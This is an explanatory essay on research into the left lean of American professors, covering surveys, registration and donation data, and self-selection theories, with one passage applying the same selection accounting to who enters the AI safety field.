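# Why professors lean left, and what that research can say about who enters AI safety

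## How far left do professors lean, and what could cause it?

Professors at American universities are, as a group, to the left of the American public. Social scientists have measured the gap since the 1950s but still disagree about its size and causes. One leading explanation is based on political typing, which is an occupation's public reputation for suiting people on one political side. On this account, academic work has a liberal reputation, so liberals seek it and conservatives look elsewhere. According to rival explanations, the job changes people's politics, or those who hire turn conservatives away. These are all possible causes of a skew, the difference between the share of a field that holds a view and the share of a comparison population that does. The skew is smaller when professors are compared with other highly educated people than when they are compared with the whole country.

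### The surveys since 1955

Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens ran the first large survey in the spring of 1955, after McCarthy-era investigations had made professors' politics a public matter. Interviewers questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges, mostly about academic freedom, with a few questions on party and vote. Democrats outnumbered Republicans 47% to 16%. Almost two-thirds of those who voted in 1952 chose the Democrat, Adlai Stevenson, who won about 44% of the national vote. Social scientists are among the more liberal academics, so these figures probably overstate how far left the whole faculty leaned at the time.

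Everett Carll Ladd and Seymour Martin Lipset used a 1969 Carnegie Commission survey that covered many fields at some 300 institutions, so they could describe the faculty as a whole. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Rise of Faculty Centrism* (2008), they found that 46% of professors called themselves left or liberal, 27% middle of the road and 28% conservative.

Surveys disagree about whether professors moved left before the late 1990s. *The Hyperpoliticization of Higher Ed* (Magness and Waugh, 2022) combines the early Carnegie surveys with a later series from the Higher Education Research Institute (HERI) at UCLA. It puts the liberal and far-left share at 44.7% in 1969, 44.8% in 1998 and 59.8% in 2016–17. But in Carnegie's own 1997 survey, 57% of professors called themselves liberal, so the lack of change between 1969 and 1998 may partly result from combining two different series. The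 rise after 1998 is harder to dismiss because it appears entirely within the HERI surveys.

In 2006, Neil Gross and Solon Simmons set out to survey professors more completely than earlier studies had. They surveyed 1,417 full-time professors, included community colleges, and followed up people who had not answered, who turned out to be slightly more conservative than those who had. Inside Higher Ed reported that 44.1% were liberal, 46.1% moderate and 9.2% conservative. The judge Richard Posner, in *Becker & Posner Debate "The Liberal Skew in Higher Education"*, compared these numbers with polls in which 18% of the American public were liberal, 49% moderate and 33% conservative. Professors were about two and a half times as likely as the public to call themselves liberal and only a little over a quarter as likely to call themselves conservative, so the shortage of conservatives was proportionally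 larger than the surplus of liberals.

That moderate group was large partly because Gross and Simmons counted people who called themselves "slightly liberal" or "slightly conservative" as moderates. They did so because these people answered policy questions much as the centrists did. On the original seven-label scale, 62% of professors were left of centre and about 20% were right of it. Lawrence Summers, the economist and former Harvard president, reanalysed the data for elite universities and core undergraduate subjects and found even less ideological diversity than he had expected.

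### Why the ratio changes from study to study

Shaw and Siddiqi (2026), in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, reviewed 24 studies from 2012 onwards and found left-to-right ratios from 2:1 to 82:1. Nearly all the studies show professors leaning left, so how researchers count and whom they count probably explain much of the spread.

Liberal-to-conservative ratios vary partly because, when there are few conservatives, a small change in their number changes the ratio a lot. The 82:1 ratio comes from the Harvard student newspaper's 2022 poll of arts and sciences faculty, in which about 1% of respondents called themselves conservative. In the newspaper's 2025 poll, 63% were liberal and 10% conservative, or roughly 6:1. Most of that drop is due to about forty conservatives in the 2025 sample of 406.

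Another problem with self-labels is that people use them loosely. In the 2006 survey, slightly more business professors called themselves conservative (24.5%) than liberal (21.3%). Yet 65.4% had voted for John Kerry, the Democrat, in 2004, and 32.1% for George W. Bush. Business faculty could therefore be described as right-leaning or left-leaning, depending on which survey question is used.

Refusals can distort a survey too. Of the 24 studies that Shaw and Siddiqi reviewed, only one found a rightward lean. In that study, a 2022 survey required by Florida law, 25.1% of instructional employees called themselves conservative and 15.7% liberal. About one in nine people replied, and the faculty union had told its members to ignore the survey. In *Are Florida's Universities Echo Chambers?*, Owens and Woodworth (2026) looked at donations instead. University employees in Florida gave heavily to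 Democratic committees, while 51% of donations from the state's residents went to Republican ones.

Party registration measures professors' politics without a questionnaire, but it is less informative about those with no party. *Politics of the professoriate* (Chin, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) matched staff records from every public university in one unnamed state to the state's voter file, using names and birth details. The records covered about 17,000 professors in each of six snapshots from 2014 to 2024. Of those registered to vote in 2024, 45.1% were Democrats, 13.6% Republicans and 40.8% unaffiliated. The usual ratio of Democrats to Republicans, here 3.3:1, leaves out the unaffiliated professors. They may vote in either party's primary in that state, and those who vote in one mostly choose the Democratic one, so the group is not quite neutral. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*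 (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) found a similar balance across 33 flagship public universities, with 41% Democrats and 12% Republicans.

Donations give by far the most lopsided figures. In the National Association of Scholars' *Partisan Registration and Contributions of Faculty in Flagship Colleges*, Langbert and Stevens checked the party registration and federal donations of 12,372 professors at highly ranked colleges. Democrats led 8.5:1 by registration and 95:1 by donations over two election cycles, with 2,081 professors giving only to Democrats, 22 giving only to Republicans and 10,260 giving nothing. Both ratios come from the same group of professors, so the sample cannot explain the difference.

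Part of the explanation is that Democrats are more likely to donate. In the 2016 cycle, 22% of Democrats in the general population contributed, compared with 10% of Republicans, but that difference would raise a Democrat-to-Republican ratio of 8.5:1 to only about 19:1. At the flagship universities Baum and colleagues studied, 40% of Democratic faculty donate, compared with 27% of Republican faculty. The Republicans who give also tend to support candidates slightly to the left of the national average, so a registered Republican can appear in the records as a Democratic donor.

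The table compares the main counts. The figures for the public's ideology and party are Gallup's for 2025, with the party figures taken from the Washington Examiner's *Americans identify as independents at record high* (2026).

| Population | Measure | Left or Democratic | Right or Republican | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US professors, 2006 (Gross and Simmons) | Self-label, "slightly" counted as moderate | 44.1% | 9.2% | 4.8:1 |
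| Same professors | Self-label, "slightly" counted with its side | 62.2% | 19.7% | 3.2:1 |
| Same professors | Vote in 2004 | 77.6% | 20.4% | 3.8:1 |
| One state's public universities, 2024 (Chin and colleagues) | Registration, among registered voters | 45.1% | 13.6% | 3.3:1 |
| Highly ranked colleges (Langbert and Stevens) | Registration | 48.4% | 5.7% | 8.5:1 |
| Same professors | Donated to one party only | 16.8% | 0.2% | 95:1 |
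| US adults, 2025 (Gallup) | Self-label | 28% | 35% | 0.8:1 |
| US adults, 2025 (Washington Examiner) | Party identification | 27% | 27% | 1:1 |

The lean varies about as much by discipline as by measure. Langbert and Stevens's ratios of registered Democrats to Republicans are 3:1 in economics, 4.6:1 in chemistry and 42:1 in anthropology. In the single-state data, Democrats make up 29% of registered faculty in computer science and technology and 58% in social work. The Republican share varies much less and is below a fifth in all 20 department groups. The departments with few Democrats mainly have many unaffiliated professors, and more than half of the computer scientists belong to neither party.

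The lean also varies by type of institution. In 2006 conservatives made up 19.0% of faculty at community colleges and 3.9% at liberal arts colleges. Researchers have mostly studied prestigious institutions. By Shaw and Siddiqi's count, eight of the 24 studies covered a single elite institution and another seven covered only top-ranked or research-intensive ones. They also observe that the most rigorous and comprehensive studies tend to produce the lowest estimates of imbalance. When a reported ratio is very high, it helps to check first whether it describes a single university, such as Harvard, or the whole country.

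The ratio of Democrats to Republicans can even mislead about the direction of change. In the state Chin and colleagues studied, the Democratic share of professors fell by 6.8 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, the Republican share fell by 4.0, and the unaffiliated share rose by 10.6. The ratio nevertheless rose from 2.9:1 to 3.3:1, because the Republican share shrank by a larger proportion. By 2024, professors there were about as likely as registered voters in the state's most highly educated zip codes to be Republicans, but still more likely to be Democrats.

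The donation study that drew the most attention in 2026 again covered prestigious universities. David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, examined faculty at 55 leading private and state flagship universities for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group. He used a score that Adam Bonica of Stanford derives from more than 850 million contribution records. It places donors and politicians on one scale, so someone who gives to Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, scores differently from someone who gives only to Ted Cruz. The Washington Examiner's *College faculty are 'only slightly less left-leaning' than Bernie Sanders* (2026) reported that the average faculty donor scored −1.02. Sanders scores −1.14. Conservative donors were almost absent, and the median business professor resembled the median humanities professor.

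UnHerd puts the list at more than 112,000 faculty, of whom only a little over a quarter had made a donation that the study could score. John K. Wilson, quoted in Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left'*, called this "an unrepresentative sample of faculty at an unrepresentative sample of colleges" and the study worthless. Primo answers that surveys and registration records are not obviously more representative. He adds that if conservatives keep quiet because they fear their colleagues, that would itself reflect badly on the universities.

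FIRE's own 2024 survey provides a rough check on this dispute because it covered the same 55 universities. In it, 59% of respondents placed themselves left of centre and 17% right of it. The response rate was under 6%, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. Still, conservatives evidently do work at these universities and identify themselves in surveys, though they hardly appear among the donors. Primo's result seems sound for the politically active quarter, but it probably overstates how far left everyone else leans.

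### Four routes to a skew

Professors lean left to some degree however one measures it. Views can become common in a field in four ways. Participants in the 2007 Harvard symposium where Gross and Simmons presented their survey were already guessing at several of them.

Self-selection means that people decide whether to seek a line of work. Summers had long favoured this explanation. He argued that clever people who like markets and profit have many careers to choose from, while those who dislike them have fewer, and academia is an attractive one. Gatekeeper selection means that admission, hiring or funding decisions favour people with certain views. Summers came to wonder about this too, and recalled the early days of racial integration in baseball, when the black players who made the teams all seemed to be stars.

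Socialisation is a change in a person's views caused by training or work in the field. Attrition is people leaving the field, which changes its mix of views if one side leaves more often. Explanations often combine several routes. Louis Menand, a professor of English at Harvard, pointed out that a humanities doctorate could take a decade and lead to no job, and asked who would start one without sharing the professors' outlook. On his account, self-selection happens when people decide whether to enter graduate school, years before any hiring committee meets, and the like-minded students who enter then affirm their professors' views.

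It helps to write the routes as a sum. Start with everyone eligible for the field. The number of liberals who end up as members equals the liberals in that pool, times the fraction of them who apply, times the fraction of those applicants whom the field accepts, times the fraction of those accepted who stay. The same holds for everybody else. Dividing the first product by the second gives a formula in odds, where odds are the share who hold a view divided by the share who do not:

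> odds of the view among members = odds in the eligible pool × ratio of application rates × ratio of acceptance rates × ratio of retention rates

Each ratio is the liberals' rate divided by everyone else's. The effect of socialisation is added afterwards. If a tenth of the non-liberal members become liberal, the liberal share rises by a tenth of the non-liberal share, minus the share of members who stop being liberal.

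In a hypothetical pool that is 30% liberal, the odds of being liberal are 30/70, or 0.43. If liberals apply at twice the rate of the others, the odds among applicants double to 0.86, which is a share of 46%. If committees then accept 12% of liberal applicants and 10% of the rest, a ratio of 1.2, the liberal share rises to 51%. If liberals are also retained at 1.2 times the rate of the others, it rises to 55%. Finally, if a tenth of the remaining 45% become liberal, about 60% of members are liberal, double the share in the pool, although no step after the first was large.

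Other explanations fit the 60% equally well. The share would also be 60% if committees favoured liberals two to one and liberals applied only 1.2 times as often as non-liberals. It would be 60% again if there were no selection or attrition and the job converted 42% of the non-liberals who entered. The final share alone therefore cannot show whether people mostly chose for themselves, as in the first example, whether there was serious discrimination, or whether the university changed minds.

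Real surveys determine only the product of the three ratios. On Posner's figures, the odds of being liberal were 0.79 among professors and 0.22 among the public, so the product would be about 3.6 if nobody changed their views and the whole public were eligible. The second assumption is false, because few people hold the degrees that professorships require. If the people who do are already more liberal than the public, whatever made them so accounts for some of the 3.6.

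When Chin and colleagues compared each professor only with their own earlier registration, the ten-year fall in the Democratic share shrank from 6.8 points to about 2.6. A little over a third of the fall therefore came from professors who changed their registration, and the rest came from differences between those who arrived and those who left. The voter file doesn't show how much of the rest was due to applicants' choices and how much to committees' choices. Some professors may also have dropped a party label because declaring one had become risky, not because they had changed their minds.

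The same accounting applies to any view that a field's members hold more often than outsiders do. The AI safety field consists of the researchers, policy staff and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The relevant view in that field is risk belief, a person's view of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. People who already worry have a reason to apply, employers and funders might prefer applicants who share the concern, colleagues might persuade newcomers, and members who stop believing in the danger have less reason to stay. Risk belief is a probability, whereas party is a category, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off (above 10%, say) before computing any odds. The share of believers will depend on that cut-off, much as the share of liberal professors depends on whether "slightly liberal" counts as liberal. The analyst also has to choose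 a comparison population, which could be the public or machine-learning researchers, but the formula requires the people who could do the work.

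## How does a profession's political reputation shape who enters it?

Most of the political sorting into academic work may happen before people apply for academic jobs. Gross and Fosse (2012), in *Why are professors liberal?*, attribute the sorting mainly to political typing, meaning academia's reputation as a place for liberals. Neil Gross, the sociologist who ran the 2006 faculty survey with Solon Simmons, developed the theory further in a 2013 book, *Why Are Professors Liberal and Why Do Conservatives Care?* In the odds formula, the theory attributes the skew mainly to different application rates, where the main application is the decision to start a doctorate.

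### From nursing to academia

The theory borrows from research on jobs that people associate with one sex. When Gross and Fosse circulated their working paper in January 2010, fewer than 6% of American nurses were men. *Professor Is a Label That Leans to the Left* (Cohen 2010) reports Gross's view that discrimination might explain some of this, but that few men ever aspire to nursing because most people think of it as a woman's career. On this view, people similarly think of journalism, art, fashion, social work and therapy as liberal, and of law enforcement, farming, dentistry, medicine and the military as conservative.

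The gender half of the analogy has some support. Polavieja and Platt (2014), in *Nurse or Mechanic?*, note that boys and girls with sex-typical aspirations are more likely to hold sex-typical jobs as adults. *The Self-Expressive Edge of Occupational Sex Segregation* finds that students at four American colleges who thought of themselves as emotional, unsystematic or people-oriented tended to enter fields with more women. Neither result concerns politics, and political views are easier to conceal or change than sex, so the analogy could fail at several points.

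Students can pick up an occupation's political reputation from sources such as the stock image of the tweedy liberal professor, their parents, politicians who mock academics, and the professors who teach them. In passages of the working paper that Inside Higher Ed quoted, the two sociologists think political identity limits which jobs come to mind at all, so that a committed liberal never seriously considers joining the police, nor a committed conservative becoming a professor. Students don't compare every career to find the best political match, and the sociologists doubt that most young people know their full range of options. In the 2013 book, as quoted in Understanding Society's *Self-selection and “liberal” professions*, Gross writes that "smart young conservatives see academe as foreign territory".

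Neil Gross gave himself as an example in UBC News' *A Q and A with Prof. Neil Gross* (2013). He said he didn't go into sociology for political reasons, but that an academic career would have seemed less of a real possibility if he had come from a conservative family.

Over the following years, liberals who can picture themselves as professors work toward advanced degrees, so they come to outnumber conservatives in graduate school. *Small Fish, Big Pond*, Bartolovich's review of the book, puts the conservative share of graduate students at 18%. Universities hire mostly from among these graduate students. These professors then teach the next generation of students, and their politics confirm the profession's reputation.

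Gross and Fosse limit the theory to young people whose political identity matters to them. Gross told Trusteeship, a magazine for university board members, that most students "aren't all that political". If so, typing directly affects only a minority of students. Future professors are a small minority too, so typing could still matter a great deal, but the theory explains less well how someone who was apolitical at 20 became a liberal professor by 40.

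The theory also predicts differences between disciplines. Over the 20th century, sociologists increasingly defined their field as the study of race, class and gender inequality, so it should draw more liberal applicants than mechanical engineering. However, this example mixes the effect of the field's reputation with the appeal of its subject. Inequality is an ideological amenity, meaning a feature of a job that people on one political side value and people on the other do not. A liberal might want to study it even if sociologists had no political reputation. Michèle Lamont, a Harvard sociologist whom Cohen interviewed, thought the theory fitted literature and sociology better than business or economics.

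### What the General Social Survey explains

Before proposing typing, Gross and Fosse tested older explanations on the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. They pooled the years 1974 to 2008 and compared professors with everyone else on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. Sen (2010), in *why academics are so liberal*, explains that their method, the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, comes from labour economists who used it to study wage gaps. In its simplest form, it calculates each trait's contribution like this:

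> contribution to the gap = (average of the trait among professors − average among others) × association between the trait and liberalism

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of professors and 10% of other people had advanced degrees, and that degree-holders were 0.3 points more liberal than otherwise similar people. Degrees would then contribute 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24 points, to the political gap between professors and other people. If the whole gap were one point, degrees would statistically explain 24% of it. The real calculation works the same way with many traits at once.

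Together, the variables accounted for about 43% of the gap. Balch's *Why Professors Are Liberal* gives the shares for the four strongest predictors. Advanced degrees accounted for 19.8% and religion for 14.7%, since professors are more often Jewish, non-religious or members of Protestant churches that are not theologically conservative. A mismatch between high education and modest income accounted for almost 13%, and tolerance for controversial ideas for 10.3%. These add up to about 58%, so they can't simply be parts of the 43%. The predictors may overlap, or other variables may have had the opposite effect.

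Growing up in a city and having fewer children contributed less. Several well-known explanations, such as professors' class background and a preference for meaningful work over well-paid work, explained little. Working for the government also explained little, although some theorists had argued that professors favour a large state because it pays them.

The sample included only 326 professors, or about nine for each year the data span. Only 8% were physical or biological scientists, compared with the 20% we would expect based on faculty surveys from the period. Still, the professors' politics look about right. Between 2000 and 2008, 43% were liberal and 9% conservative, almost the same as in Gross and Simmons's much larger survey.

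The GSS result on economic opinions is less trustworthy. Gross and Fosse found no difference between professors and other people, but 44% of the professors had no answer recorded on one of the main questions, about government efforts to reduce income differences. On the same question, worded identically in the 2006 faculty survey, professors gave the liberal answer 17.8 percentage points more often than the public.

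Even with a larger sample, the percentages would show associations, not causes. Nearly all professors need an advanced degree, so they are bound to have more of these degrees than the public. Education might have made degree-holders liberal, or liberals might have been more eager to get degrees, perhaps because academia already had a liberal reputation. Sen adds that some unmeasured trait could influence both the predictors and people's politics.

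The unexplained 57% isn't evidence for typing either, because it contains whatever the variables missed, which could include reputation, discrimination, personality or measurement error. Cohen wrote that intentional discrimination "turned out not to play a significant role", but the GSS doesn't record how universities treat applicants, so this analysis couldn't have shown that. The paper itself is more careful, presenting typing as a theory that fits its findings but is "not directly testable with our data".

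### How academia got its reputation

Gross traces the reputation to the Progressive Era, between 1890 and the 1920s, when reform-minded social scientists clashed with the philanthropists who funded the new research universities. Stanford's co-founder, Jane Stanford, for example, wanted the economist Edward Ross gone because of his political views. In 1915 professors founded the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), which argued that trustees should not be able to punish them for their opinions. By Bartolovich's account of the book, Gross considers this a decisive moment because the argument over academic freedom showed the public that at least some professors, even if only a few, held views that might need protecting.

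Later conflicts renewed the impression. The historian Jennifer Ratner-Rosenhagen, reviewing the book for The American Prospect (2013), describes several such "imprintings", including the New Deal, when academics took up social reform; McCarthy's hunt for communists in the 1950s; and the campus unrest of the 1960s.

Conservatives also did much to spread the reputation. In an excerpt from the book, Salon's *Why conservatives hate college* (2013), Gross describes how William F. Buckley and his magazine *National Review* attacked liberal academics from the 1950s onwards. The conservative movement then contained traditionalists and libertarians who often fought one another, and it looked undemocratic because it defended the rich. Attacking an intellectual elite gave both factions a common opponent and let conservatives present themselves as the defenders of ordinary people. Gross doubts that Buckley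 planned this. He thinks the attacks caught on because they worked, in part because conservative graduates remembered course readings that treated their views as a kind of abnormality.

For many people, opposing professors became part of being a conservative. A young conservative who grew up with that idea had a reason to rule out academia before meeting a professor. Gross told Cohen that, ironically, the more conservatives complain about academia's liberalism, the more likely it is to stay liberal.

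This history gives good reasons why academia could have gained a liberal reputation, but it is much weaker evidence about what students in 1920 or 1950 believed when they chose careers. Gross describes the 20th century as largely a story of "endogenous reproduction", meaning that academia kept recruiting liberals because it was already known for employing them. But he also told Trusteeship that professors moved to the centre-left in the 1950s, further left in the 1960s and 1970s, and slightly right in the 1980s, in line with national trends. National politics evidently kept affecting the faculty after the reputation had formed.

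### Can a reputation sustain itself?

A simple model shows how strong a reputation would have to be. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from data. Suppose that equally many liberals and conservatives could do academic work, and that each new cohort replaces the last one completely:

> next cohort's odds of being liberal = a × (current odds)^k

Here *a* is a fixed difference between liberals and conservatives in their taste for the work. If *a* is 1.5, liberals are one and a half times as likely as conservatives to choose the work when the field is politically balanced. The parameter *k* measures how strongly the field's political reputation affects that choice. At *k* = 0 nobody cares who is already in the field, and at *k* = 1 any existing imbalance carries over in full to the next cohort.

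When *k* is below 1, the odds settle at *a* raised to the power 1/(1 − *k*). With *a* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.5, they settle at 1.5 squared, or 2.25, which is a liberal share of 69%. The table also shows what happens to an earlier skew when the two sides like the work equally.

| Pull of reputation (*k*) | Long-run liberal share if *a* = 1.5 | Share after four cohorts if *a* = 1, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
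| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 71% |

In this model, reputation can make a small skew much larger. A modest difference in taste that would by itself make a field 60% liberal makes it 84% liberal when *k* is 0.75. But reputation is poor at preserving a skew that nothing else supports. If the faculty takes about 30 years to turn over completely, it has done so fewer than four times since 1915. Without another cause, even a faculty that was 80% liberal in 1915 would by now have moved most of the way back to balance, unless reputation's effect was very strong (*k* close to 1).

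History alone also has trouble explaining why the skew grew. With *a* = 1 and *k* no higher than 1, a skew can shrink or stay the same but never increase. Yet in the HERI surveys, the liberal share of professors rose by 15 percentage points between 1998 and 2016–17. Something else must have contributed, such as a difference in taste, a change in who was eligible, or new political conflicts that had the effect McCarthyism had earlier. If *k* were above 1, small leads would grow by themselves, but they wouldn't stop until almost nobody from the other side was left.

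The model assumes that students know the field's real composition, which they probably don't. Suppose *a* = 1, *k* = 0.5, and students believe the odds of a professor being liberal are twice what they really are. The field then settles at odds of 2, or 67% liberal, even though liberals and conservatives like the work equally. This is the mechanism behind Gross's "irony". Accurate but unrepresentative figures could have the same effect. For example, a conservative student might read that Democrats outnumbered Republicans 95 to 1 and not notice that the ratio was for donors.

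The model also helps answer a common complaint that the theory is circular, since it says academia is liberal because liberals join it and liberals join it because it is liberal. Ratner-Rosenhagen agrees in The American Prospect that the theory sounds circular "and indeed it is", but thinks the phenomenon is no less probable for that. Causation can run in a loop from one cohort to the next. The argument becomes circular only if the skew is the only evidence of the reputation, so the theory needs separate evidence of what students believe about academia before they choose a career.

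### Why else might liberals prefer academic work?

If the model is roughly right, at least one other cause must operate alongside typing. Most of the candidates are older explanations that Gross wanted to replace, and they are reasons *a* could be greater than 1.

The evidence counts against the idea that conservatives are scarce in academia because they care more about money. In the GSS data, ranking high income as the most important feature of a job had no meaningful association with politics. In a 2004 student survey that Gross and Fosse cite, moderates cared most about being well off, and liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.1 on a four-point scale. If money were the explanation, moderates should be the group most missing from academia.

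Income might also matter relative to education. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that intellectuals have a lot of education and culture but only moderate incomes, so they have less reason than business people to defend the economic order. A mismatch between education and income did predict liberalism in the GSS, but the researchers weren't sure whether it makes people liberal or whether jobs with this mismatch happen to attract liberals. Balch points out that police officers and career soldiers also have more status than pay, but are mostly conservative.

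Personality is a third possible explanation. The political scientists Matthew Woessner and April Kelly-Woessner think values and personality traits largely explain why academia attracts liberals and not conservatives. Charbonneau (2010), in *The latest on lefty profs*, writes that Gross and Fosse's findings echo theirs. But Gross and Fosse reject the claim that conservatives have a psychological need for order and certainty, calling it "theoretically thin and empirically problematic". They also reject the idea that professors are liberal because liberals are smarter. Yet one factor in their own results is tolerance for controversial ideas, which might well be a matter of temperament. They measured it by asking whether racists and militarists should be allowed to speak, write or have a book in a library. Balch suspects that professors simply know which answer a good liberal ought to give.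 If he is right, the questions partly measure liberalism itself, so the answers can't explain why professors are liberal.

Religion predicted more of the gap than anything except degrees, and is perhaps the most serious rival explanation. According to the working paper, academia has a reputation for being secular as well as liberal. If devout students stay away because universities seem godless, and devout students are mostly conservative, the faculty will lean left even if nobody considers party politics when choosing a career. Balch objects that universities were once more religious than the surrounding culture, with many clergy on their faculties. Their present secularism therefore also needs explaining, and may itself be a result of selection.

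Family plans look less important, although the GSS is poorly suited to testing them. It counts the children professors already have, so it can't distinguish people who avoided academia because they wanted a large family from people who had fewer children because their training took so long.

Yancey (2015), in *Both/And Instead of Either/Or*, reviews accounts based on income and culture, personality, and values, and finds Gross's version of self-selection more convincing than any of them. That seems fair of each rival account on its own, but several small differences in taste could still combine to give an *a* of 1.5, which is enough for typing to produce a large skew. A change in the job itself would help separate the explanations. For example, higher academic salaries should attract more conservatives if money keeps them away, but should have little effect if reputation does.

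### Does the theory excuse exclusion?

Conservative critics accept that academia has a liberal reputation but dispute who is responsible for it. Balch, writing for the National Association of Scholars, accuses Gross of blaming the victim. He argues that a bright conservative undergraduate may reasonably conclude after four years on campus that colleagues would be unfriendly and that their hostility would harm his or her career. Staying away would then be a sensible response to professors' behaviour, and calling it self-selection would hide that. Thorne, in *Typecasting*, says more bluntly that conservatives are wary of academia because academia cares little for them.

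It is hard to divide the skew between choice and discrimination. Conservatives who don't apply because they expect unfair treatment lower the conservative application rate just as those who prefer another career do. A large gap in application rates therefore doesn't clear universities of responsibility. Yancey adds that when most people in a department share a political outlook, their ordinary preference for like-minded company can be enough to discourage others, even if nobody intends harm.

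In *Reflections on Academic Liberalism and Conservative Criticism*, Woessner and Kelly-Woessner are generally receptive to typing but report some evidence that students don't find academia hostile or unpleasant. This counts against Balch's account of why conservatives leave. It counts less against Gross's account, because students can find academia pleasant and still never imagine working there.

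The economist Daniel Klein disputes the comparison with nursing. In remarks that Econlib (2010) reproduced, he said he had never dreaded telling an acquaintance that he was a professor, and had never heard another non-left professor mention such dread. But Klein and his friends became professors, so the reputation hadn't deterred them. His stronger evidence, which Econlib (2010) also quotes, is that Republican-voting members of scholarly associations were significantly more likely to work outside academia. In anthropology and sociology, 43% of the Republicans did. These people had already chosen a scholarly field despite its reputation, so something later reduced their numbers in academia. The figures can't show whether universities turned them down or they preferred other work.

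Bartolovich, an English professor, criticises Gross's analogy with gender-typed work from the left. Scholars of gender-typed work usually ask who benefits from it, for instance through low wages in jobs that women do, and seldom treat it as a historical accident that people's choices sustain. She thinks Gross should have asked who benefits from liberal universities, and suggests that businesses are content with slightly liberal ones because they produce graduates who can think critically.

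Gross answered his conservative critics in *Professors are overwhelmingly liberal. Do universities need to change hiring practices?* (Los Angeles Times, 2016). He wrote that graduate students are about as liberal as professors, so picking new professors from among them at random would still produce a very liberal faculty. He also argued that recent political correctness can't be what keeps conservatives out of graduate school, because graduate students have leaned left for at least half a century. His team had sent matched fictitious enquiries to graduate programmes and found no statistically significant bias against conservatives. He concluded that false accusations of intolerance frighten young conservatives away from academic careers.

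The robot argument is sound for hiring committees, but it leaves open why graduate students lean left. They were liberal long before today's campus disputes, so those disputes didn't start the imbalance, though they could be adding to it. His conclusion also depends on the accusations being false. Where they are true, conservatives who repeat them are giving students useful information, even if fewer conservatives apply as a result.

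The two sides disagree less about quotas. Gross wrote that universities should neither keep conservatives out nor fast-track them in, and Thorne thinks it would be wrong to force them in or out. Gross told the University Post that people who worry about the gap should mentor young conservatives, encourage them to enter academia and stop demonising it. Balch replied that women and ethnic minorities had never had to rely on mentoring alone. Their campaigns also used sit-ins, lawsuits, recruitment targets and official oversight of search committees.

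## Did professors hold their views before they entered?

If self-selection explains most of the skew, future professors should already lean left as students, before an academic job could have changed their minds. Surveys of professors can't test this because they only reach people who have already entered academia. Several researchers have instead used surveys of adolescents and students, which record their politics and plans years earlier.

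### From college age to graduate school

The sociologists Ethan Fosse, Jeremy Freese and Neil Gross used Add Health, a study that began following the health of 90,000 American adolescents in 1994–95 and also collected data on their politics and education. They wanted to know whether people's politics at 18 to 26 predicted who was in graduate school at 24 to 32 (Jaschik 2011, *Liberal Academic Self-Selection*). They left out anyone without a bachelor's degree. By the later interviews, about 550 people had enrolled in doctoral programmes.

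People who were liberal at college age were more likely than moderates or conservatives to go on to a doctorate. Among those seeking a doctorate, 49% were liberal and 18% were conservative, compared with 35% and 23% of the whole pool. The odds of being liberal were therefore about 1.8 times as high among doctoral students as in the whole pool.

Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about 1.5 to 1 in the pool and 2.7 to 1 among the doctoral students. In the 2006 faculty survey the ratio was 3.2 or 4.8 to 1, depending on how one counts people who are "slightly" liberal or conservative. Entry to graduate school could therefore account for much of the imbalance, though probably not all of it. The surveys used different scales and covered different generations, so it is uncertain how much is left to explain.

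The sociologists also looked for traits that might explain why liberals were keener on graduate school. If a trait explains this difference, the difference should shrink when we compare people who have that trait to the same degree.

Controlling for high-school grades and vocabulary test scores did shrink the link between liberalism and graduate study. Wood, in *Unnatural Selection*, nonetheless lists the theory that liberals are smarter among the explanations that failed. That seems too strong, because academic preparation or ability probably explains part of the link.

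The other possible explanations did worse. Conscientiousness and a vivid imagination didn't explain the link. Materialism had a small, statistically insignificant association with graduate study. People who married early were 3.7 percentage points more likely to pursue a doctorate, the opposite of what the family explanation predicts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The study found no sign that religious faith affected whether people went to graduate school or stopped at a bachelor's degree. This weakens the explanation that looked like the most serious rival to typing in the General Social Survey data. Religion could still matter at another stage, for example by steering devout students towards particular majors. The study also had only about 550 doctoral students, so it could have missed modest effects.

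During graduate school, 36% of these doctoral students became more liberal and 23% became more conservative. Many people who never went to graduate school also moved left over the same years, so the doctorate probably caused only part of the change.

### Equal grades, different plans

Matthew Woessner and April Kelly-Woessner studied an earlier step, whether students want to do a doctorate at all. Woessner, a conservative Republican, wrote in AAUP's *Rethinking the Plight of Conservatives in Higher Education* that he had expected to find that poor treatment put conservative students off. The couple used a 2004 survey of 15,569 college seniors by HERI, the UCLA institute that also produces the faculty series.

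*Conservative students more practically oriented* (2007) found that liberal seniors were twice as likely as conservative seniors to be considering a PhD (18% versus 9%). The share was 24% on the far left, 11% on the far right and 13% among all seniors.

Ability doesn't explain that difference, because liberal and conservative students reported nearly identical grades. Grades and vocabulary did explain part of the liberal advantage in the Add Health result, but liberals could have an academic advantage over moderates and none over conservatives. Maranto and Woessner note in *Diversifying the Academy* that moderates were the students least well placed for an academic career.

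Treatment by professors didn't explain much either. Liberal students had more contact with professors outside class and did more research with them, but the difference was too small to explain the gap in doctoral plans (Wilson, 2008, *Conservatives Just Aren't Into Academe, Study Finds*). Liberal and conservative students were about equally satisfied with college overall, although conservatives were less happy with their social science and humanities courses.

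The larger differences were in students' majors and goals. A third of conservatives majored in professional fields such as business, which lead straight to jobs, compared with 18% of liberals. Liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one in the humanities and social sciences. Conservatives cared more about money and raising a family, while liberals cared more about writing original work and contributing to science. Much of the gap remained unexplained, and Woessner said that he and his wife were not suggesting causality.

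The findings on money and family are hard to reconcile with Add Health, where neither materialism nor early marriage kept people out of graduate school. Conservatives may care more about money and family without this having much effect on who enrols. Or these priorities may discourage students from considering a PhD but no longer matter much among those serious enough to apply. In either case, the seniors' answers alone can't show that money and family keep conservatives out.

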